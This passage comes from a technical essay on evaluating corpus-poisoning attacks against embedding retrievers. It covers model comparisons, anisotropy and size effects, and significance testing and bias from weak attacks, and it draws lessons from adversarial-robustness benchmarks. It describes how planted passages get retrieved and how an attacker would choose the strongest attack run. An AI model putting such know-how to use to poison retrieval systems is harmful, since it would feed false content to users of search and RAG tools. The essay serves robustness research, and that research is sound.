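Some of the other correlations on MS MARCO are just as high, including 0.91 for misspelled queries, but they aren't independent support. Misspellings reduced search quality by about 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed and 17% for BGE-M3, compared with 6% to 12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. The models most affected by misspellings also stand out under poisoning, so any property that distinguishes them from the other models would correlate with both effects.

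Li and colleagues call their correlations "small-sample signals" and give most weight to those that recur across datasets. The link between anisotropy and poisoning success doesn't clearly recur, since they describe it as significant only on MS MARCO. HotpotQA should be more informative because success there ranges from 0% to 55%. Linq is much easier to attack than DIVER on HotpotQA, but DIVER is the easier target on MS MARCO. Anisotropy could explain both results only if it differed considerably between the two corpora.

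A better attack could also change the correlation. For instance, if GTE's zeros come from a failed search, its true position on the chart is unknown, and with only seven points, one misplaced point can shift the correlation a lot.

### Two weaker predictors

The other measure of geometry, IsoScore, is near 1 when a model's vectors vary about equally in all dimensions and near 0 when most of the variation is in a few. It can lead to a different conclusion from average cosine similarity because it does not depend on where the vectors are centred. Vectors clustered around one direction have a high average cosine similarity, but they can also have a high IsoScore if they are spread evenly around that direction.

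IsoScore's correlation with poisoning success was 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these is significant. The 95% interval for the highest one runs from −0.20 to 0.94. All three correlations are positive, which, if real, would mean that models that use their dimensions more evenly are easier to poison. The two measures relate isotropy to poisoning success in opposite directions, which is a reason not to treat "isotropy" as one property.

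Spectral norm correlated even less with poisoning, at 0.39 on MS MARCO, 0.01 on NQ and −0.04 on HotpotQA. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Li and colleagues averaged it over the main matrices in each network as a rough measure of how strongly a small change in the input can affect the output, since smoother networks might be harder to attack.

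These results don't rule out a real relationship either. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.01 has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.76. Li and colleagues give better reasons to doubt this measure. They point out that the theory behind it concerns small continuous changes, whereas an attacker replaces whole tokens, and that normalisation and other parts of the network weaken the link between individual matrices and the final vector.

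### Larger versions of the same model

Comparing different sizes of one model avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues attacked the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, which have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with 50 passages each. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 25.1% on the smallest model to 11.0% on the largest. The trend was the same on MS MARCO. On NQ, the 4-billion model was slightly more robust than the 8-billion one.

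The three models share a tokeniser and a similar training recipe, so this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. But there are only three, and they differ in vector dimension as well as size, with 1,024 dimensions for the smallest and 4,096 for the largest. With the same attack settings, the search may also end further from its target on a larger model.

When Chang and colleagues planted passages optimised for other models, the average success rate fell from 91% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 81% on the largest. Unequal search effort on the target model can't explain this decline, because the search ran on each target only to build that model's own passages. But the rates are coarse, and the differences are small.

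Model size predicts attack success poorly across model families. MiniLM, the smallest of the nine retrievers in the GASLITE comparison, is the second hardest to attack. On MS MARCO, attacks succeeded less often against BGE-M3, which has about half a billion parameters, than against ReasonEmbed, which has 8 billion.

ReasonEmbed and the largest Qwen3 retriever both build on Qwen3 and use 8 billion parameters, 4,096 dimensions, cosine similarity and last-token pooling. Yet the attack succeeded on 24.1% of HotpotQA queries for ReasonEmbed and 11.0% for Qwen3. On MS MARCO, the rates were 10.1% and 0.3%. Training must matter a great deal, unless the instructions in front of the queries account for the difference. The gap between the two models on HotpotQA is about as large as the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 retrievers.

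### Changing the geometry by training

Li and colleagues also tried to change anisotropy directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on MS MARCO with an extra penalty for passages whose vectors were too similar. On FiQA, the average cosine similarity was 0.801 without the penalty and 0.139 with it, while ordinary search quality was 35.5 on nDCG@10 in both cases.

Li and colleagues then tested the model on queries with misspellings, swapped words, synonyms, paraphrases and missing function words, and found it no more stable overall. They conclude that average similarity is useful for diagnosing fragile models but not as a training target in its own right.

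That conclusion covers changes to queries. The paper reports no poisoning test of the retrained model, so whether anisotropy makes a retriever easier to poison remains open. The two kinds of robustness needn't go together, because a misspelling moves one query a short distance, while a poisoning attacker looks for a single point close to many queries. Under the simple geometry above, reducing the average similarity from 0.801 to 0.139 would mean that a real passage has to cover 27% of the gap between average and perfect similarity to beat the centre, down from 47%. If crowding makes a retriever easier to poison, a change this large should have a visible effect.

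The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Qwen3-0.6B is a small model, Li and colleagues already have the attack running on it, and the attack's 25.1% success rate on HotpotQA is high enough for a drop to be detectable. They would have to build new passages for the retrained model and for a copy trained without the penalty, because passages built for the original would probably fail on both.

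Li and colleagues' second intervention tested whether GTE is stable because, unlike most retrievers built on language models, it lets each token use the text on both sides of it. They converted Qwen3-0.6B to work the same way and found no consistent improvement, though they note that such a conversion may need far more training than they gave it. They suggest that neither intervention alone is enough to reproduce GTE's robustness, including its 0% attack success under poisoning. The experiments can't support the claim about poisoning because they didn't include a poisoning test of the modified models.

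### Isolating one property

The seven cosine models in the 2026 correlation differ in almost every property an evaluator might want to study. BGE-M3 uses first-token pooling, ReasonIR averages its tokens, and the other five use the last token. All except BGE-M3 put an instruction before each query. The models' embeddings range from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, and their training data and tokenisers also differ. Because there are more differences than models, it's impossible to identify which one matters through statistical adjustment, and adding another seven unrelated models would help only a little.

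A more informative design would start from one pretrained network and train several copies on the same data, changing one property at a time. To study the effect of vector length, four copies would be enough for a first test: dot product with averaging, dot product with first-token pooling, and cosine with each kind of pooling. If the dot product makes a model easier to attack only when combined with averaging, the copy with both should be much easier to attack than the other three. If the dot product has this effect by itself, both dot-product copies should be easier to attack than the cosine copies.

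An evaluator could reduce anisotropy without any training by subtracting the average query vector from every query vector and the average passage vector from every passage vector, then rescaling all the vectors to length 1. This removes most of the crowding and leaves the network, tokeniser and training data unchanged. The attack would have to optimise its passages with this step included. If poisoning success fell but ordinary search quality did not, crowding would be the likely cause of the model's vulnerability. Copies of the model trained with crowding penalties of different strengths could then show whether success falls steadily as crowding decreases.

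The Qwen3 family is a good place to start testing the effect of model size because its developers designed the vectors to work when shortened. An evaluator could cut the vectors from all three sizes to 1,024 dimensions, which would remove one difference between the models. Running the centroid reference on each size would help show whether a larger model has a safer arrangement of vectors or is merely harder to search.

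Each version also needs several training runs, because two copies trained with the same recipe but different random seeds may differ in how easy they are to poison. None of these studies measures how large that difference is, so an evaluator can't tell whether a gap between two versions comes from the property that was changed or from the random seed.

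## Telling real differences between models from noise and weak attacks

Two retrievers can have different attack success rates even if they are equally easy to poison. The test queries may happen to suit the attack on one of them, or the attack's search may happen to start from a better passage on one. Using more queries and more runs reduces both effects. But the attack may also be worse at finding one model's weaknesses than the other's. More queries and runs can't correct that, because a weak attack gives much the same misleading rate every time.

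### Where the variation comes from

The test queries are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different success rate. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent queries, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval is about two standard errors either side of *p*. At a rate of 20%, this margin is 12 percentage points with 43 queries, 3 points with FiQA's 648, and 1 point with 6,980.

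The formula is too optimistic when several attacks share a query. In their 2026 study of adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues edited three irrelevant passages for each of 97 queries. That makes 291 attacks, but a query that is easy to attack with one passage is probably easy with the other two. Before testing for significance, they combined the results for each query so that each counted once.

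Random seeds are a separate source of variation. In the 2025 repetition by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation over five seeds was as high as 21 points for a single passage on NQ. Using more passages reduces this variation, but ten may not be enough. In the group's 2026 comparison, ten passages succeeded on 49.0% of MS MARCO queries for Contriever-ms, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The 95% interval for the average is 39% to 59%, and one further run could plausibly fall between 24% and 74%. With 50 passages, the standard deviation was 1.6 points.

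These standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of test queries, because the queries were the same for every seed. A confidence interval calculated from the number of queries leaves out random variation in the attack's search.

In a concept test, the results also depend on which subjects are chosen. Across the eight subjects in the nine-retriever comparison, most models' rates had standard deviations of 8 to 15 points with ten passages. If those eight are treated as a sample of the subjects an attacker might choose, each model's average is uncertain by about 7 to 13 points either way. Adding more queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter, wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of subjects. GTR-T5 and MiniLM are only 7 points apart, but their difference may still be reliable if both models' rates tend to rise and fall on the same subjects. An evaluator can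 check this by subtracting one model's rate from the other's on each subject.

Results vary most between datasets. With 50 passages, Linq's rate minus DIVER's was −5.9 points on NQ, −7.7 on MS MARCO and +30.3 on HotpotQA. The average difference is 5.6 points, but its 95% interval runs from −48 to +59 if the three datasets are treated as a sample of all possible datasets. The experiment therefore shows which model is easier to attack on each of these three datasets, but gives almost no evidence about which would be easier to attack on another.

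### A test that may have used only 43 queries

The 2025 repetition includes one run of the original code per retriever with 50 passages on MS MARCO. The five success rates are 4.7%, 11.6%, 25.6%, 95.3% and 97.7%. The paper lists 6,980 test queries for MS MARCO, but 2, 5, 11, 41 and 42 successes out of 43 queries would give the same rates. If each rate were equally likely to be any one-decimal value from 0% to 100%, all five would fit 43 queries by chance about once in six million.

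This mix-up would also be easy to make, because the overview table in BEIR lists 6,980 queries for MS MARCO next to the label "test". According to ir-datasets, a software package for loading search datasets, BEIR's MS MARCO test split has 43 queries (*Dataset Card for beir/msmarco/test*) and the development split has 6,980 (*Dataset Card for beir/msmarco/dev*). A researcher could copy 6,980 from the table while the code loaded the 43 test queries.

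The averages over five seeds mostly fit as well. Five runs of 43 queries would give multiples of 1/215, and all but one of the MS MARCO averages are such multiples. This is weaker support, since about a fifth of all one-decimal values would fit by chance and the exception is still unexplained. The count of 43 queries is therefore still inferred from arithmetic, and checking the line of code that loads the queries would settle it.

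If the inference is right, the 11.6% is 5 successes in 43 queries, and its 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula for small samples, runs from about 5% to 25%. With 6,980 queries, the same rate would have an interval of 10.9% to 12.4%. The three lowest rates belong to ANCE and the two DPR models. Their intervals would be 1% to 15%, 5% to 25% and 15% to 40%, so the order of these three would be uncertain. Contriever and Contriever-ms would differ by one query, but the large gap between them and the other models would still be clear.

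The inference doesn't extend to the other comparisons. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported rates of 0.1% and 2.6% on MS MARCO, neither of which is possible with 43 queries. The 2026 comparison lists the 43 queries as a separate dataset, and its MS MARCO averages include 0.1% and 0.3%, which are too small to come from five runs of 43 queries.

### Two retrievers 1.4 points apart

With 50 passages on NQ, Li and colleagues (2026) found a success rate of 5.2% for Qwen3 and 3.8% for ReasonIR. The standard deviations over five seeds were 0.6 and 1.0. To judge whether the difference of 1.4 points is more than luck, first find its standard error:

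√(0.6²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.52.

The difference is 2.7 standard errors. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups of runs to vary by different amounts, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.7 points and a *p*-value of about 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the two models had the same average. Taken alone, this result would pass the usual 5% threshold.

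But eight models make 28 pairs, and nobody picked this pair in advance. If all eight models were equally easy to attack, about 1.4 of the 28 tests would still pass the threshold by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair needs a *p*-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The *p*-value for Qwen3 and ReasonIR is far above that, and the corrected interval for their difference runs from about −1.2 to 4.0 points.

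The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because most of the other pairs clearly differ. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Tamber and colleagues used for their own comparisons, is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, stopping at the first failure. On NQ, 26 pairs pass, including Linq and ReasonEmbed at 14.8% and 11.9%. Qwen3 and ReasonIR come next and narrowly miss their threshold of 0.025. BGE-M3 and DIVER, half a point apart, fail by a wide margin.

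A near miss deserves little weight. The published figures have one decimal place, and rounding alone could move the *p*-value anywhere from 0.02 to 0.05. The test also treats the 3,452 NQ questions as fixed. Drawing new ones would add up to 0.5 points to the standard error, enough for even the uncorrected interval to include zero.

The same two models differ clearly on HotpotQA, where the rates are 11.0% and 0.7%, and the difference remains significant even after Bonferroni correction. So ReasonIR is probably harder to attack than Qwen3 with this method, but the NQ result adds little evidence for this.

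A large gap between models can be as uncertain as a small one. With ten passages on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 8.7% of queries for ReasonEmbed and 3.7% for DIVER. ReasonEmbed's rate is more than twice DIVER's, but its standard deviation was 4.1 points, and the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.05 before any correction.

### Mixed-effects models for search quality

Testing one pair on one dataset at a time uses only part of the data. For ordinary search quality, Li and colleagues combined nine retrievers and 30 datasets with *linear mixed-effects models*. These are regressions that estimate some effects individually (fixed effects) and treat others as random draws from a wider population (random effects). Each nDCG@10 score is a sum:

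score = overall average + model + category + model × category + dataset + query + error.

Li and colleagues fitted three regressions, one with categories for the type of task, one for the type of query and one for the source of the corpus. Each regression has fixed effects for the retriever, the category and their interaction, which allows for a retriever doing especially well or badly in one category. It also has random effects for the dataset and the query, which account for some datasets and queries being harder for every retriever. From each regression, Li and colleagues calculated what each retriever would score in each category on a dataset of average difficulty.

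This handles some of the imbalance between datasets, which range from 43 queries to 10,000. But the estimates can be far from the actual scores, which would matter for attack success too. ReasonEmbed's estimated score for collections from online forums is 4.5 out of 100, and Li and colleagues describe forums as its greatest weakness. Its actual scores on the nine forum datasets range from 35.5 to 56.4, and it beats Qwen3 on seven of them, although Qwen3's estimate is 39.8.

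The cause is Quora, which supplies 88% of the forum queries and on which ReasonEmbed scores 40.5 points lower than Qwen3. The dataset and query effects are the same for every retriever, so they cancel when two retrievers are compared, leaving the average gap over all queries. Weighting the nine gaps by query count gives 35.3 points, exactly the difference between the two estimates. The regression then applies Quora's large deficit to a forum dataset of average difficulty, where there are far fewer points to lose.

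### A version for attack success

Li and colleagues used these regressions only for search quality, so a version for attack success is a proposal. The outcome for one query is yes or no, which calls for a *logistic* regression. It adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = overall level + model + dataset + query + model × dataset + seed.

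The embedding model is the fixed effect because the aim is to compare these particular retrievers, and the other factors are random effects. Working with odds keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% then counts as about as large as one from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds.

The model × dataset term is meant to prevent the Quora problem. It accounts for Linq being unusually easy to attack on HotpotQA without implying the same for other datasets, and it keeps a large dataset from determining the comparison alone. In a concept test, the subject would replace the dataset.

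Each seed effect belongs to one attack run, which is one set of passages built for one model on one dataset. A set that happens to be strong does better on many queries at once. With 50 passages, the 2026 comparison produced about 713,000 yes-or-no outcomes from 120 runs. A regression without the seed term would treat those outcomes as independent and make the estimates look far too certain.

Three datasets are too few to estimate how much datasets vary, so for now it is safer to report each one separately. If an attack never succeeds on a model, as with GTE, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. The evaluator can then add a mild prior assumption that rules out extreme values, or report an upper limit on the success rate. For zero successes in *n* queries, the 95% limit is about 3/*n*, which is 0.09% for NQ, and it applies only to the passages tested.

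### Why more data can't correct a weak attack

A weak attack biases the measured success rate downward. If the best possible set of passages would succeed on 40% of queries but the search finds a set that succeeds on 10%, testing ten times as many queries will only give a more precise estimate of 10%. The shortfall also differs between models, as it did when a weak attack made E5 look safer than MiniLM.

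Agreement between seeds does not rule out a weak attack. GTE's rates have a standard deviation of 0.0 in every test, but a search that fails every time would also produce 0.0.

Tamber and colleagues showed this bias by changing only the size of the search. They compared a standard retriever with one they had trained to resist simple typing changes, such as swapped or duplicated words. The smaller search kept 8 candidate texts at each step, tried 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps. The larger one used 16, 16 and 512, so it could try 16 times as many texts. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more under the smaller search than under the larger one. More test queries would have made this exaggerated benefit look more certain.

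They therefore also report how many steps the attack needs. With the larger search, a medium dose of this training reduced success only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but it raised the average number of steps from 63 to 161. The step count still separates the models when nearly every attack succeeds. (It counts a failed search as 512 steps, so the true average is probably higher.)

Averaging over seeds also introduces a smaller bias. A real attacker can run the search five times, try each set of passages on sample queries and plant the best one. If the success rates follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For Contriever-ms with ten passages on MS MARCO, that would be about 58% instead of 49%. A white-box test is meant to find the worst case, and the best run is closer to it than the average is.

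### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers met the same problem earlier. Their attacks change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount to make the classifier give the wrong label. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and a weak attack makes this share look too high.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to try several different attacks, and to design at least one for the defence under test. They also recommend checks that expose a broken attack. For example, more steps shouldn't make an attack less successful, and an attack with no limit on pixel changes should succeed on every image.

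Croce and Hein (2020) turned part of this advice into a standard test called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. They tested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking that tests every entry with AutoAttack and also accepts results from other attacks when they are stronger.

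A standard test still has limits. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) broke 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each one, and argued that designing such attacks can't be fully automated. Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) questioned whether *RobustBench* measures a realistic danger. They found that its usual pixel changes are easy to detect, and that results on its small images don't carry over well to larger ones.

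A fair comparison of retrievers needs one threat model, with the same corpus, target queries, budget, passage length and required message for every model. It also needs several attacks, because testing only with the attack used in training can overstate the benefit of that training. In a test of rerankers by Tamber and colleagues, training against HotFlip reduced HotFlip's success from 97.9% to 88.3%, but an attack that swaps in words suggested by a language model still succeeded on 91.4% of attempts against the retrained model.

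Taking the worst result for each query also carries over, but it applies directly only when the attacker knows the queries. The attacker can then build a separate passage for each query, so a query should count as a success if any of the attacks succeeds on it. When the queries are unseen, the attacker has to use one set of passages for all of them. Counting a success whenever either of two attacks works would be equivalent to letting the attacker plant both sets, which doubles the budget. The evaluator should instead use the attacker's sample queries to choose the best attack for each model and subject, then measure that attack on held-out queries.

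Image classifiers that take the same images can be attacked under exactly the same limit on pixel changes. Planted passages have no equivalent limit, because they are new text and needn't resemble anything. A limit of 50 tokens is only a rough substitute, since the amount of text in 50 tokens depends on the tokeniser.

### Curves over budget and *k*

The attack has no natural size, so any single budget is arbitrary. A curve of success against budget shows how much the comparison depends on the budget. It also shows how many passages an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. The last column below estimates the number needed to succeed on 10% of HotpotQA queries, assuming that success rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget between the two measured points.

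| Retriever | 10 passages | 50 passages | Passages needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 22.7% | 55.0% | fewer than 10 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8.7% | 24.1% | about 11 |
| DIVER | 3.7% | 13.5% | about 28 |
| Qwen3 | 0.8% | 11.0% | about 43 |
| ReasonIR | 0.1% | 0.7% | more than 50 |

At 50 passages, DIVER and Qwen3 look similar, but an attacker would need about 1.5 times as many passages to reach 10% on Qwen3 as on DIVER. These estimates are rough. Seed variation alone could put the figure for ReasonEmbed anywhere from under 10 to about 17. Measurements at 20 and 30 passages would improve the estimates, though each new budget requires a new set of passages.

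A curve over *k* needs no new passages. Both kinds of curve should show the spread over seeds as a band. If two models' curves cross, neither is safer in general, and the choice depends on the budget and the number of results the system uses.

### Rankings that allow ties

A ranking from one to eight suggests that every position is certain. The corrected tests on NQ support a ranking with two ties:

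| Position | Retriever | Attack success, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest to attack) | Contriever-ms | 94.8% |
| 2–3 | BGE-M3, DIVER | 21.2%, 20.7% |
| 4 | Linq | 14.8% |
| 5 | ReasonEmbed | 11.9% |
| 6–7 | Qwen3, ReasonIR | 5.2%, 3.8% |
| 8 | GTE | 0.0% |

This order applies to one attack and one fixed set of queries. To allow for new queries as well, an evaluator can use a *bootstrap*. Each round randomly draws queries from the test set and whole attack runs, with repeats allowed, then ranks the models on the drawn results. After a few thousand rounds, the evaluator can report the range of ranks that each model had in 95% of them. Each round should use the same drawn queries for all models, so that a hard draw doesn't count against only one of them. With only five runs per model, the ranges will tend to be too narrow.

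A ranking of models should include their rates, because the gaps between neighbouring models vary widely. On NQ, Contriever-ms is 74 points above the next model, while BGE-M3 and DIVER are half a point apart.
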